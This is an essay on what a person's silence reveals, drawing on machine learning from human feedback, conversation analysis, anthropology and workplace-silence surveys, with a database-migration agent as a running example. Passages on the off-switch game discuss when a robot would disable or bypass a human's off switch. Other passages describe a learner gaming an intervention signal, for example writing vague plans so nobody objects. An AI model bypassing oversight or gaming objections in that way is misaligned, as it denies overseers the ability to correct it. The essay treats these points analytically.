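Loftin and colleagues model each trainer with one probability of staying silent after an action the trainer thinks is correct and another for an action the trainer thinks is wrong. A third probability accounts for mistakes in the trainer's judgment. In their example, a trainer who mainly rewards stays silent 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. With the average error rate of 8.5% that they estimated for volunteers, this trainer would stay silent after 17% of correct actions and 83% of wrong ones. If the agent initially put the chance that an action was wrong at 10%, silence from this trainer should raise it to 35%. If the trainer mainly punishes and the two silence probabilities are swapped, silence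 should lower it from 10% to 2.2%.

So an agent that is wrong about the trainer's habit will draw the opposite of the correct conclusion from silence. The paper's first algorithm, SABL, needs the habit specified in advance, while the second, I-SABL, infers it. Where explicit praise or blame has already shown which action is correct, I-SABL checks how often the trainer stays silent after correct and incorrect actions, then uses those rates to interpret silence elsewhere. In a study with 43 users, 26 of whom finished training at least one dog, I-SABL reached fully correct behavior in significantly fewer steps than a version of SABL that ignored silence. The two did not differ significantly in the steps needed to reach 50% or 75% correct, probably because I-SABL first needs enough feedback to work out the habit.

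The database agent could use the same method if it learned which past plans were flawed. But in the model, the trainer's habit is fixed, and silence depends only on whether the trainer thinks the action is right. An engineer may correct the agent freely in a private chat but say nothing once the manager has written "looks good". If the agent learned the engineer's habit in private, it would put far too much weight on silence in public.

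People may be less willing to criticize even a virtual dog if it cries out when punished. The dog did this in two of the Mechanical Turk experiments. In both, trainers mostly gave rewards in 24% of sessions, compared with 14% and 10% in the comparison groups. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

### When the supervisor does not step in

Robots that learn under supervision receive no objection most of the time, because the supervisor usually just watches. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treated this silence as evidence. A human expert watched a one-tenth-scale car drive around a track and took the controls when it was about to do badly. The algorithm labeled the driving "good enough" while the expert did nothing, except for the last 15 steps before a takeover, which it labeled bad.

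The method of Spencer and colleagues, which also learned from the stretches when the expert did not intervene, produced smoother driving than a rival method that learned only from the expert's corrections. The rival needed less expert driving to stop hitting the walls, 223 samples against 311, but its car weaved because it had learned mostly from emergency recoveries.

The backward labeling would also work for a software team. If an engineer objects to step six of a migration, the agent shouldn't treat their silence on steps four and five as approval, because they may already have been watching the problem develop.

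Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert steps in as soon as the robot leaves the region the expert considers good enough. In simulation, they varied how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who rarely did so gave the simulated car too little correction to learn from. In another experiment, an expert who judged similar situations inconsistently limited how well the car could drive. A supervisor who finds it difficult to step in will resemble the passive expert, so the driving they leave uncorrected will include a good deal that they dislike but don't think worth a confrontation.

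Later work shows that a system that aims only to avoid being stopped can fail at its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon under a supervisor that stopped it only for descending too fast near the ground. A policy trained just to avoid interventions was never stopped, but it learned to do this by staying away from the ground and so never landed.

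How much a supervisor's silence reveals depends on which behaviors would keep interventions to a minimum. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, only the best behavior qualifies. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular disaster, many behaviors meet the standard, including useless ones. One measure of how informative the supervisor is is the largest gap in true performance between any two qualifying behaviors. The smaller the gap, the more the supervisor's silence reveals. A database agent trained only to avoid objections could likewise learn a useless behavior, such as writing plans so vague that nobody finds anything to object to.

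Their remedy is to keep the robot close to a policy it had before the interventions began, so that it avoids being stopped while still using the earlier policy's information about the task. With this addition, the spacecraft landed. The remedy works only if the earlier policy contains information beyond the intervention signal. A policy built from that signal alone didn't help. All their supervisors were simulated. They tested delays and random errors, but not a supervisor who held back for fear of the consequences.

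Data from real people suggest that the timing of silence also matters. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or gone backwards for a while. The robot's current action was about equally good when they stepped in and when they didn't, although many earlier models assume that people react to each bad action. When the researchers built the effect of recent progress into a simulated supervisor, it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real users did.

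If people judge a stretch of work rather than each step, an agent shouldn't record every step that draws no objection as approved. *MILE* (2025), a method that models when and how people intervene, acknowledges a similar limit. It uses only the current moment to model interventions, although people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take control. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, which isn't true of the engineer who confuses the live database with the test copy.

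The people in these robot studies were there to correct a machine and had little to lose by doing so. Their silence was therefore probably more informative than silence in a workplace channel, but it was still hard to interpret.

### When objecting has a price

The off-switch game is the best-known formal model of a human who could object and doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can press the switch or let it go ahead. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what the plan is worth to her.

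A rational human presses the off switch whenever the plan would harm her. If she leaves the robot on, the robot can conclude that the plan is not harmful. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than acting at once, and it is better if the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

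In the migration case, suppose a sound plan is worth 20, a flawed one is worth -100, and 10% of plans are flawed. Acting at once is worth 8 on average. Waiting for someone who stops every flawed plan raises that average to 18, and waiting for an engineer who stops only 30% of them raises it to 11. Even a weak veto is therefore well worth having, although the agent learns little when the engineer doesn't object.

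The inference from silence relies on the human choosing solely by what the plan is worth to her. In the game, she bears the harm and loses nothing by pressing the switch. In the engineer's case, the company bears most of the loss, while the engineer bears the consequences of contradicting the manager. Suppose the engineer loses 20 by objecting and feels a tenth of any loss to the company. A perfectly rational engineer would object only to losses greater than 200. The engineer would never object to a flaw that loses the company 100, so the agent could conclude from silence only that the engineer knows of no flaw that would lose the company more than 200.

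Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They model a person who makes random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and who is as likely to stop a slightly good plan as to allow a slightly bad one. An intimidated person errs only toward silence, and may do so when a great deal is at stake. A confident robot has a reason to bypass people who often press the switch by mistake. It has no such reason when people are merely too quiet, because the objections they do make are still reliable.

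*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game. The human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper warns against building AI systems on learning models that ignore uncertainty.

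Jeon and colleagues describe the off switch as a choice between two options, "off" and doing nothing. In their model, people usually pick the option with the better outcome, and the chance of picking each one rises exponentially with its value. They warn that a robot may get the set of options wrong, since nobody states it. A robot can also misjudge the penalty a person faces for choosing an option. Suppose a sound plan is worth 2 to the engineer, a flawed plan −2 and a stopped plan 0, and each unit of value multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. If objecting carries no penalty, the engineer lets a flawed plan pass 12% of the time, and silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.5%. If objecting carries a penalty of 3, the engineer lets a flawed plan pass 73% of the time, and silence lowers the chance of a flaw only to 7.6%. An agent that ignored the penalty would underestimate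 this risk by a factor of five.

The risk of objecting also complicates an idea that Jeon and colleagues call meta-choice. When people can respond in several ways, the way they choose is itself evidence. If somebody switches a robot off rather than nudging its arm, the robot can infer that a nudge would not have been enough. An AI system that applies the same reasoning to an engineer who asks "Does the billing job move over too?" instead of typing "stop" could wrongly infer that the concern is mild, because the engineer may have picked the question as the safest way to raise a serious one.

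An agent can offer an easier way to object. If the message included a button that delayed the migration by a day without showing who had pressed it, the engineer's burden from objecting might fall from 3 to 1. In the same example, the chance of a flaw after silence would then fall from 7.6% to 3.0%. The agent would have better grounds for going ahead when nobody pressed the button, because an engineer who knew about the billing job probably would have pressed it.

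## Recorded conversations and fieldwork: what silence means in different communities

A formula with a single speak-up rate treats an engineer as either objecting or staying silent. In conversation, people can also hesitate, hedge, agree to half of a proposal, or wait for the other person to back down. Linguists have recorded and timed these moves, and anthropologists have described communities where silence follows different rules.

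### Quick agreement and slow disagreement

Conversation analysts record talk that would have happened anyway, such as phone calls between friends. They transcribe it closely enough to show overlapping words, drawn-out sounds and pauses timed to the tenth of a second, then look at what each speaker does next. If someone asks a question, hears nothing and asks again in simpler words, that is evidence of how they took the silence. The method shows how people treat a silence in conversation, but not what the silent person thought, unless that person reveals it later.

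Anita Pomerantz used this method in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984) to study responses to opinions. Listeners who agreed usually did so at once, often in stronger terms than the speaker had used. Listeners who disagreed tended to pause, begin with "well" or "uh", agree with part of the opinion first, or ask the speaker to repeat it. Some never stated their disagreement. Conversation analysts call the quick responses "preferred" and the delayed ones "dispreferred". These labels describe the form of a reply rather than the speaker's wishes, so a person who is glad to turn down an invitation will usually still hesitate first.

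Speakers can take silence as a sign that the answis no. *Silence in Intercultural Communication* (Nakane, 2007) reproduces an example in which one person asks whether another will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, the person who asked supplies the answer, "Probably not." The database agent instead treats several hours of silence as permission to proceed.

Pomerantz also found an exception for self-criticism, where the preferred response is to disagree. A friend who hears "I'm so stupid" should deny it quickly, because a pause sounds like agreement. The wording of an agent's message could therefore change what a reply means. If the agent writes "I've probably got this plan wrong", a quick "no, it's fine" may only be reassurance.

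A short delay before a reply is weak evidence of disagreement. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) examined 195 replies in recorded phone calls and found no systematic difference between the usual timing of acceptances and refusals. Refusals and other dispreferred replies were clearly more common only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more.

Listeners do adjust their expectations after a gap of about that length. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* reports an experiment in which people heard requests, offers, proposals and invitations, each followed by a "yes" or a "no". The researchers measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is larger when a word is unexpected. When the reply came after 300 milliseconds, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After a full second, the two did not differ.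 The listeners had apparently stopped expecting a yes, but they showed no sign of expecting a no.

### Response times in ten languages

Researchers have described Finns, Japanese people and several Indigenous American peoples as slow to reply and comfortable with silence. Nakane points out that many of these descriptions rest on personal impressions. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested the idea with recordings of ordinary conversation in ten languages, including Danish, Japanese, Lao and Tzeltal, a Mayan language.

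Researchers measured the time between a yes-or-no question and the response in several languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review that summarizes the results, gives an average across the languages of 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. Danish speakers were the slowest, at 469 milliseconds, and Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds. The Japanese average can be so close to zero because some people start to answer before the question ends, which counts as a negative gap.

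In all ten languages, people confirmed something faster than they denied it, and they responded faster when they also nodded or shook their heads or when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so used to the tempo of their own language that a quarter-second difference feels dramatic, and that this may explain why visitors describe whole cultures as silent.

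Other studies complicate the ranking. In *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds. Earlier work on the same recordings found an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, well above the Danish figure, although it covered only 62 questions and used somewhat different methods. Japanese speakers also look less exceptional in other settings. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives average gaps of 380 milliseconds in English, 363 in German and 389 in Japanese for people arranging travel by phone. These geometric means leave out overlapping replies, so they will be longer than averages that include them. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent study of 24 languages that put the average at only 59 milliseconds.

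The timing data are evidence against the idea that Japanese people are slower to answer. They are weak evidence of how often people speak up, because they come from conversations in which somebody did respond. Speakers of a language might answer friends within a fifth of a second and still rarely contradict a manager. A direct question also puts much more pressure on people to reply than an announcement in a chat channel does.

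Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, compared how native speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in their home countries judged pauses. They altered telephone conversations based on a real call between friends, so that one friend agreed to a request or with an opinion after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Participants then rated how willing that friend seemed, or how much that friend seemed to agree.

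Ratings fell in all three groups as the gap grew, even though the reply was always positive. Average ratings also differed between the groups, which Roberts and colleagues interpret as reflecting different expectations of agreement. A voice assistant trained on data from American listeners would therefore correctly interpret a long pause before "sure" as suggesting reluctance in Italy or Japan, but its estimate of the degree of reluctance might be wrong.

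### Silence among the Western Apache

Some silences last much longer than a second or two. Keith Basso (1970), in *To Give up on Words*, described when Western Apache people at Cibecue, Arizona, chose not to speak. Strangers on the same work crew might say nothing to each other for days, and people suspected that a stranger who was quick to talk wanted something. Courting couples sat together in silence. When children came home from boarding school, their parents let them do most of the talking at first, while they worked out how much the children had changed.

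*Amerindian Silence* summarizes other cases from Basso's account. People did not answer insults from someone who had lost control, for instance through drink, because they saw no point in trying to reason with that person. They kept quiet around mourners out of consideration, and did not speak to a patient during a healing ceremony, out of respect for the powers involved.

Basso argued that in all these situations, people found their relationship to someone present ambiguous or unpredictable. Parents did not know whether a child still respected their ways, and nobody could predict what an enraged person would do. His explanation is one ethnographer's interpretation of one community, and he did not count how often people kept silent in comparable situations. But it describes a kind of silence that has nothing to do with accepting or rejecting what somebody has said, as when a person lets an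 insult pass without agreeing with it.

A newly installed AI agent's position is also unclear, since the team might see it as a tool, a junior colleague or a spokesman for the manager. If Basso's explanation holds beyond Cibecue, some of the early silence around an agent would reflect doubt about how to treat it rather than any view of its plans. That engineers behave this way is a guess, but if they do, that would be a reason not to infer a team's habits from the agent's first few weeks.

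Even when people use silence to answer a question, its meaning can depend on the community. Nakane cites reports that a woman's silence after a marriage proposal means yes in Japanese and no among the Igbo of Nigeria.

### Japanese students in Australian seminars

Nakane interviewed 19 Japanese students at Australian universities and found that their biggest worry was their silence in class. She also surveyed lecturers, recorded three Japanese students in their seminars, and then interviewed participants about what had happened. She filmed high-school lessons in Japan as well, to see which habits the students might have brought with them.

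Some of the silence was deliberate. Students withheld answers to protect their own face and critical comments to protect someone else's, whereas Australian students more often voiced a criticism but softened it. But students also stayed silent because they struggled with English, needed longer to react, or were unsure whether a point was relevant. Sometimes, when a student paused after a lecturer's question, a classmate spoke first or the lecturer began to expand the question. An observer who recorded only which students spoke could not have distinguished a student with nothing to say from one who was about to answer.

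Nakane explored the stereotype of the silent Japanese student but did not accept it as an explanation. One study she reviews found that British learners of Japanese also used silence when they spoke Japanese, so speaking a second language may explain part of what observers attribute to culture. In other studies, Asian students who kept quiet in class asked their classmates questions privately or went to the lecturer afterwards.

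A longer wait may help. In a 1981 study at a school on the Odawa reserve in Canada, which Nakane also describes, Indigenous students responded more to an Indigenous teacher who waited an average of 4.6 seconds for an answer than to a non-Indigenous teacher who waited 2.0 seconds. Because the study compared only two teachers, we can't separate the effect of waiting from other differences between them. An objection window of several hours leaves time for slow typing, but an engineer who has difficulty writing English could still lose the chance to object if the agent starts work as soon as the first colleague approves.

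### When a spoken "yes" or "no" is unreliable

A spoken "yes" can be harder to interpret than silence. The linguist Diana Eades documented gratuitous concurrence among Aboriginal people in Australian police interviews and courts. The term means saying "yes" to a question, often one from a person in authority, whether or not the speaker agrees or even understands the question. The "yes" can be a way to show cooperation or to end hostile questioning.

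One of Eades's main examples concerned consent. In 1994, six police officers in Brisbane picked up three Aboriginal boys, aged 12 to 14, drove them about 14 kilometers to an industrial area at night and left them there. Prosecutors charged the officers with depriving the boys of their liberty. At a hearing in 1995, a defense lawyer suggested to one boy that he had known he didn't have to go with the police. The boy said no. The lawyer told him not to lie and repeated the question until he said yes. The magistrate concluded that the boys had gone willingly and dismissed the charges. Eades had published a handbook in 1992 to help lawyers recognize gratuitous concurrence, and she later argued that the defense had exploited the same pattern.

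Eades did not regard the pattern as unique to Aboriginal people, and the questioner's power clearly mattered in the hearing. Her evidence comes from close analysis of particular cases, so it can't show how often a yes is false. It does show that a yes given under pressure may be very weak evidence. An agent that repeats "Can you confirm that you have no concerns?" until the engineer confirms would have an explicit approval on record without having learned anything more about whether the engineer has concerns.

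In *R v Anunga* (1976), a judge in Australia's Northern Territory set out guidelines for police who interview Aboriginal suspects. After explaining the right to silence, an officer should ask the suspect to explain the warning back, phrase by phrase, rather than ask whether they understand and accept a "yes". The agent could likewise ask an approver to describe what will happen to a payment made at 6 p.m. To answer correctly, the manager who wrote "looks good" would have had to learn about the billing job.

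A "no" can also be an unreliable sign of what someone wants. In taarof, a Persian system of ritual courtesy, people may make offers they don't want accepted and decline offers they would like to accept. A guest may refuse tea once or twice before accepting it, and the host is supposed to keep offering. A shopkeeper may say the goods are free, and the customer is supposed to insist on paying. Acceptance can also be ritual, as when someone politely defers to another person's choice while hoping for a different one.

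Iranians judge whether an offer or refusal is sincere or taarof (ritual politeness) from the relationship, the tone and how often the person repeats it. People can also ask each other to drop the taarof, although this request may itself be a courtesy. An assistant that offers help once and takes "please don't trouble yourself" literally might disappoint a user who expected a second offer. Treating every refusal as ritual would be much worse, because the assistant would override people who meant no. The assistant can safely repeat the offer and wait for a yes before acting.

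### Why people avoid contradiction

The best-known general explanation comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which drew on English, Tamil and Tzeltal. They started from the idea of face and called any act that endangers it, such as a criticism or a request, a face-threatening act. The seriousness of the threat, W, depends on three things:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in that culture. For the engineer, D is high if they have never met the manager, P is high because the manager has authority, and R is high because the correction would be public. A private message would reduce R but not D or P.

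Brown and Levinson argued that people choose more cautious strategies as W rises. The examples in the table apply their five strategies to the migration.

| Strategy, from least to most cautious | What the engineer might write |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "Stop. This breaks billing." |
| Soften it with friendliness | "Great plan! Shall we move the billing job first?" |
| Soften it with deference | "Sorry to bother you, but could this possibly wait a day?" |
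| Hint | "Does the billing job move over too?" |
| Don't raise it | Nothing |

If this account is right, an agent that looks only for explicit objections will miss more objections as the matter becomes more sensitive. The problem could be worse for serious flaws, because they may be more embarrassing for the manager who approved the plan.

Critics have questioned how universal the theory is. Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued in the late 1980s that it gives too much weight to an individual's wish to avoid imposition. Japanese speakers choose polite forms to show that they recognize their place in a relationship, even in a sentence that threatens nobody. Sofia Koutlaki similarly argued in 2002 that a repeated offer in taarof can raise the face of both people, so describing it as a threat misses its purpose.

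The formula has had mixed support. Roger Brown and Albert Gilman tested it on dialogue from four Shakespeare tragedies in 1989 and found that power and the size of the imposition affected politeness roughly as predicted. Distance did not, and how much the characters liked each other mattered more. Nakane also cites Maria Sifianou's objection that silence, which Brown and Levinson treat as the most cautious option, can be the least polite one because it leaves the other person to work out what is wrong. The theory is most useful here as a list of what may deter an objection, but it doesn't supply numbers that an agent could put into Bayes' rule.

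Edward T. Hall's *Beyond Culture* (1976) drew a broader distinction between high-context communication, where most of the meaning lies in the situation and in what people already know about each other, and low-context communication, where most of it is in the words. Writers on business often place Japan at the high end and the United States near the low end. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) does the same, and gives the example of a colleague who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who expects to miss the deadline might say "No", while a Japanese employee might signal the same doubt with a phrase that literally translates as "It is possible", which would read as agreement.

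Hall's distinction describes such misunderstandings well, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person will do. In *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008), Peter Cardon reviewed more than two hundred articles that used the distinction and noted that Hall had never explained how he ranked countries. Differences within a country can also be large. At a Thanksgiving dinner that the linguist Deborah Tannen recorded, the New Yorkers talked quickly and overlapped, and the Californians found them dominating. How directly people speak also depends on the setting. Nakane cites research in which Japanese people argued openly in private and said a direct "no" at home, though rarely in public.

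### What a chat message leaves out

People in a room can see a colleague frown or look away, and can notice when a "yes" comes late. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) tested some of the audible cues by altering simulated phone calls in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*. Listeners judged the other speaker less willing as the pause before "yeah" or "sure" grew from 0 to 600 to 1,200 milliseconds. A drawn-out "yeah" also suggested reluctance, mainly when the pause was too short to make reluctance clear. Both cues affected judgments more than pitch did.

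Typed text removes the length of the "yeah" and the speaker's gaze and intonation. It records timing only as a timestamp, and an hour's delay has no fixed meaning when people may be in meetings or asleep. An agent could compare how long a person took to reply with their usual reply time, but the comparison would be weak unless the agent knew what else they were doing. A video call would restore some of the cues, but the agent would still need to know the person's normal pauses and gaze.

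Even readers who share a language can interpret the same words differently. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 23 British and 26 American participants to rate written remarks such as "You've been very helpful". British readers took "quite" as weaker than American readers did, particularly before negative words such as "concerned" or "difficult". The researchers then had a narrator describe the scenes, so that no character had a reason to be polite. The difference over "quite" persisted, and separate ratings of how polite each phrase sounded did not explain it. In their computational model, the best explanation combined different literal meanings with different assumptions about why a speaker would bother to add an extra word.

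The samples were small and the differences modest, but they could matter when someone has already toned down an objection. If an American engineer writes that they are "quite concerned" about the billing job, a British manager may take this as a mild reservation and let the migration go ahead.

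## Surveys, interviews and accident reports: who stays silent at work

Recordings show how people delay or soften disagreement, but not how many people never voice it. Researchers study silence at work by asking employees what they have kept to themselves, or by searching accident records for warnings that nobody gave. The most widely used numbers on power distance come from a survey that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, helped design at IBM.

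### How Hofstede measured power distance

According to the Geert Hofstede exhibition, a website about his work, IBM surveyed staff in over 70 countries and Hofstede analyzed 117,000 questionnaires. The questions covered matters such as pay, working conditions and relations with the boss. Hofstede recalls in *The concept of culture* that he first tried to compare individuals, but eventually found that the answers made much more sense as country averages. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, but ranking the secretaries by country gave the same order as ranking the engineers.

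He built the power distance index (PDI) for his book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) from three questions. One asked how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). The other two described several types of manager and asked which type the respondent's own boss resembled and which type the respondent would prefer. The formula is:

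PDI = 135 − 25F + A − C

F is the average answer to the question about fear. A is the percentage of respondents who said their boss decides alone, whether or not the boss then explains the decision. C is the percentage who preferred a manager who consults people before deciding. The constant 135 puts most scores between 0 and 100.

Only F concerns fear of disagreeing, and it measures what respondents see around them rather than what they do themselves. Two countries can also have the same index but different levels of reported fear. The index is 40 if F is 3, A is 40 and C is 60, and also if F is 4, A is 55 and C is 50, although employees in the second country report less fear. A later version, the *International Questionnaire (VSM 2013)*, still includes a question about fear, now worded as how often subordinates are afraid "to contradict their boss".

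LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reprints the scores from a 1997 book by Hofstede. Malaysia scores above 100 because Hofstede added it after he had fixed the scale.

| Country | Power distance index |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 |
| Philippines | 94 |
| Mexico | 81 |
| India | 77 |
| France | 68 |
| South Korea | 60 |
| Japan | 54 |
| United States | 40 |
| Netherlands | 38 |
| Great Britain | 35 |
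| Denmark | 18 |
| Austria | 11 |

### The dispute over Hofstede's method

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known attack on the method in 2002. He objected that Hofstede drew conclusions about whole nations from the staff of one company, and sometimes from very few of them. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds of the survey, and the first round in Pakistan had 37. Hofstede considered the single employer an advantage, because people who did similar jobs under similar rules differed mainly in nationality. McSweeney answered that this doesn't make IBM's staff typical of their countries. Working for an American computer company may have been far more unusual in some countries than in others.

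Hofstede (2002) replied that McSweeney had not addressed how well the country differences held up on other data. Hofstede had given the questionnaire to managers at a business school in Lausanne and found the same dimensions. In 2000, Ashleigh Merritt ran a larger test with about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Her country scores for power distance correlated at 0.87 with Hofstede's, but only when she used different questions from his; his own questions and formulas worked less well. The country differences therefore seem to extend beyond IBM, though Merritt's result gives less support to Hofstede's exact index.

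Although he had written a book with Hofstede, Minkov (2017) states in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has ever fully replicated it.

The scores are also about fifty years old. *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* (Yi, 2026) surveyed 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Great Britain and New Zealand. The countries still differed, but by less than Hofstede's rankings suggest. Yi wrote a new questionnaire that also covered family life and society, so the different questions may explain some of the narrowing.

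Differences between jobs can be as large as differences between countries. In the British, French and German IBM data, Hofstede's index ran from about 90 for unskilled workers to about 8 for the managers of professional staff, nearly as large a gap as the one between Malaysia and Austria. If the migration team's junior engineer and its manager come from the same country, they share a national score but may have very different ideas about who can contradict whom.

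### What employees say they keep to themselves

Power distance is at best an indirect measure of silence. For a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about silence directly. The employees came from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 34 of them (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", followed by fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%), the belief that speaking up would be useless (25%), and fear of retaliation or punishment (22.5%).

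The 85% figure includes anyone who had kept quiet at least once, whether they did so once in ten years or every week. The interviewers also did not count the occasions on which people spoke up, so an agent could not use the figure to estimate how often its team speaks up. The interviewees' reasons for silence are more useful. They worried more about their reputation and relationships than about formal punishment, and a company rule against retaliation would leave those worries in place.

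James Detert and Amy Edmondson found a similar problem at a large technology company that had formal channels for complaints. About half of the nearly 200 employees they interviewed felt that it was not safe to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they traced much of this to unspoken rules that people bring with them from earlier jobs, school or family life. They then developed survey questions for five of these beliefs:

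- The boss probably feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences, such as how the boss behaved. A manager who would welcome a correction may therefore never get one, because the employee is following a rule learned under someone else. In the migration channel, the engineer would break at least one of these rules by contradicting the manager in public, and perhaps a second by raising the billing problem without evidence or a fix. A private message would remove the audience but wouldn't help an engineer who thinks a concern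 needs proof, so the agent might also say it wants to hear half-formed doubts.

Much of the research on what makes speaking up easier concerns psychological safety, the belief that people on a team can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 136 samples totaling more than 22,000 people, Lance Frazier and colleagues found that supportive relationships with leaders are associated with greater psychological safety. Most studies of this kind are surveys at one point in time, so they can't show whether supportive leaders make people feel safe or whether people who feel safe rate their leaders more kindly.

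Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies to examine whether speaking up and staying silent are opposites, and found that the two are largely separate. A person can make many suggestions and still withhold an important one. Psychological safety was more closely related to how often people held back, while a sense of having some influence was more closely related to how often they spoke. An agent that learns from chat logs could therefore misread an engineer who posts ideas every day, because those posts are only weak evidence that the engineer would object to a plan the manager likes.

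There is less evidence on silence towards AI systems. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. This result concerns checking rather than objecting, but people who don't check output are less likely to find errors they could object to. It suggests that r in the earlier formula, the chance that a person recognizes a flaw, may often be low even where v, the chance of reporting it, is high.

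### Reasons for silence in 33 countries

Large comparisons of employee silence across countries are rare. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, surveyed 8,222 employees in 33 countries between 2014 and 2019. Participants thought of situations in which a colleague or supervisor had acted wrongly or inefficiently, then rated how often they had stayed silent for each of twelve reasons, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). The reasons fell into four groups: resignation because they expected nothing to change, fear of suffering for speaking, a wish to protect others from embarrassment or trouble, and self-interest, such as avoiding extra work.

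| Sample | Resignation | Fear | Protecting others | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.60 | 2.58 |
| China | 2.57 | 2.35 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Denmark | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 2.18 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.52 |
| Great Britain | 3.91 | 3.48 | 3.64 | 2.45 |
| Canada (English-speaking) | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| Croatia | 4.60 | 3.69 | 4.56 | 2.59 |

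The Chinese sample reported the least silence from fear and the English-speaking Canadian sample the most. This does not show that Canadians are more afraid of their bosses than Chinese employees are, because the samples do not represent their countries. All the Chinese participants came from the Shenzhen area, and only 11% were managers, compared with 43% of the English-speaking Canadians. Knoll and colleagues also suggest that people may define the situation differently. Where people think employees ought to speak up, a failure to do so may be more memorable.

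People in different countries also have different habits when answering surveys. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. Timothy Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared 19 countries and found less automatic agreement where power distance was high, while Anne-Wil Harzing (2006) compared 26 and found more. Researchers can't subtract the bias without knowing its direction. The Chinese averages are below the overall average for all four motives, and the English-speaking Canadian averages are above it for all four. A difference in answering habits would produce this pattern, but a real difference in silence could too.

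Knoll and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying tendency chose the same numbers in every country. The data failed the strictest version of the test, so they compared countries using a statistical method that tolerates some mismatch. The table shows the raw averages.

Knoll and colleagues also compared the motives with power distance, using scores from GLOBE, a research program on leadership and culture that measures it differently from Hofstede. GLOBE had scores for 22 of the samples. Where power distance was higher, people reported more silence out of resignation and to protect others, with standardized coefficients of 0.38 and 0.40, where 0 means no relationship. The coefficient for fear was only 0.13, and they conclude that power distance is not associated with fear-based silence. That conclusion seems too strong, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to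 0.44, which is compatible with no relationship and with one as strong as the other two.

The finding on resignation matters when designing ways to object. An anonymous button protects an engineer who is afraid, but does little for one who thinks the manager has already decided. That engineer might be more willing to object after seeing evidence that earlier objections had changed the agent's plans.

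### Why a national average says little about one person

Country accounted for 5% to 8% of the variation in the four motives, and 5% for fear. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang had pointed out in 2005 that country explained a similar share of the variation in individual answers in Hofstede's own data, about 4%. Knoll and colleagues note that researchers in this field regard 5% as a fairly powerful effect for something as remote as a society, but it is still a poor basis for a guess about one colleague.

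The two samples furthest apart on fear-based silence, China and English-speaking Canada, had averages 1.5 points apart, but answers varied widely within each, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.79. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would report more fear-based silence than a randomly chosen Canadian about a quarter of the time. Most pairs of countries are much closer together, so using nationality to guess which of two people reports more would work little better than chance.

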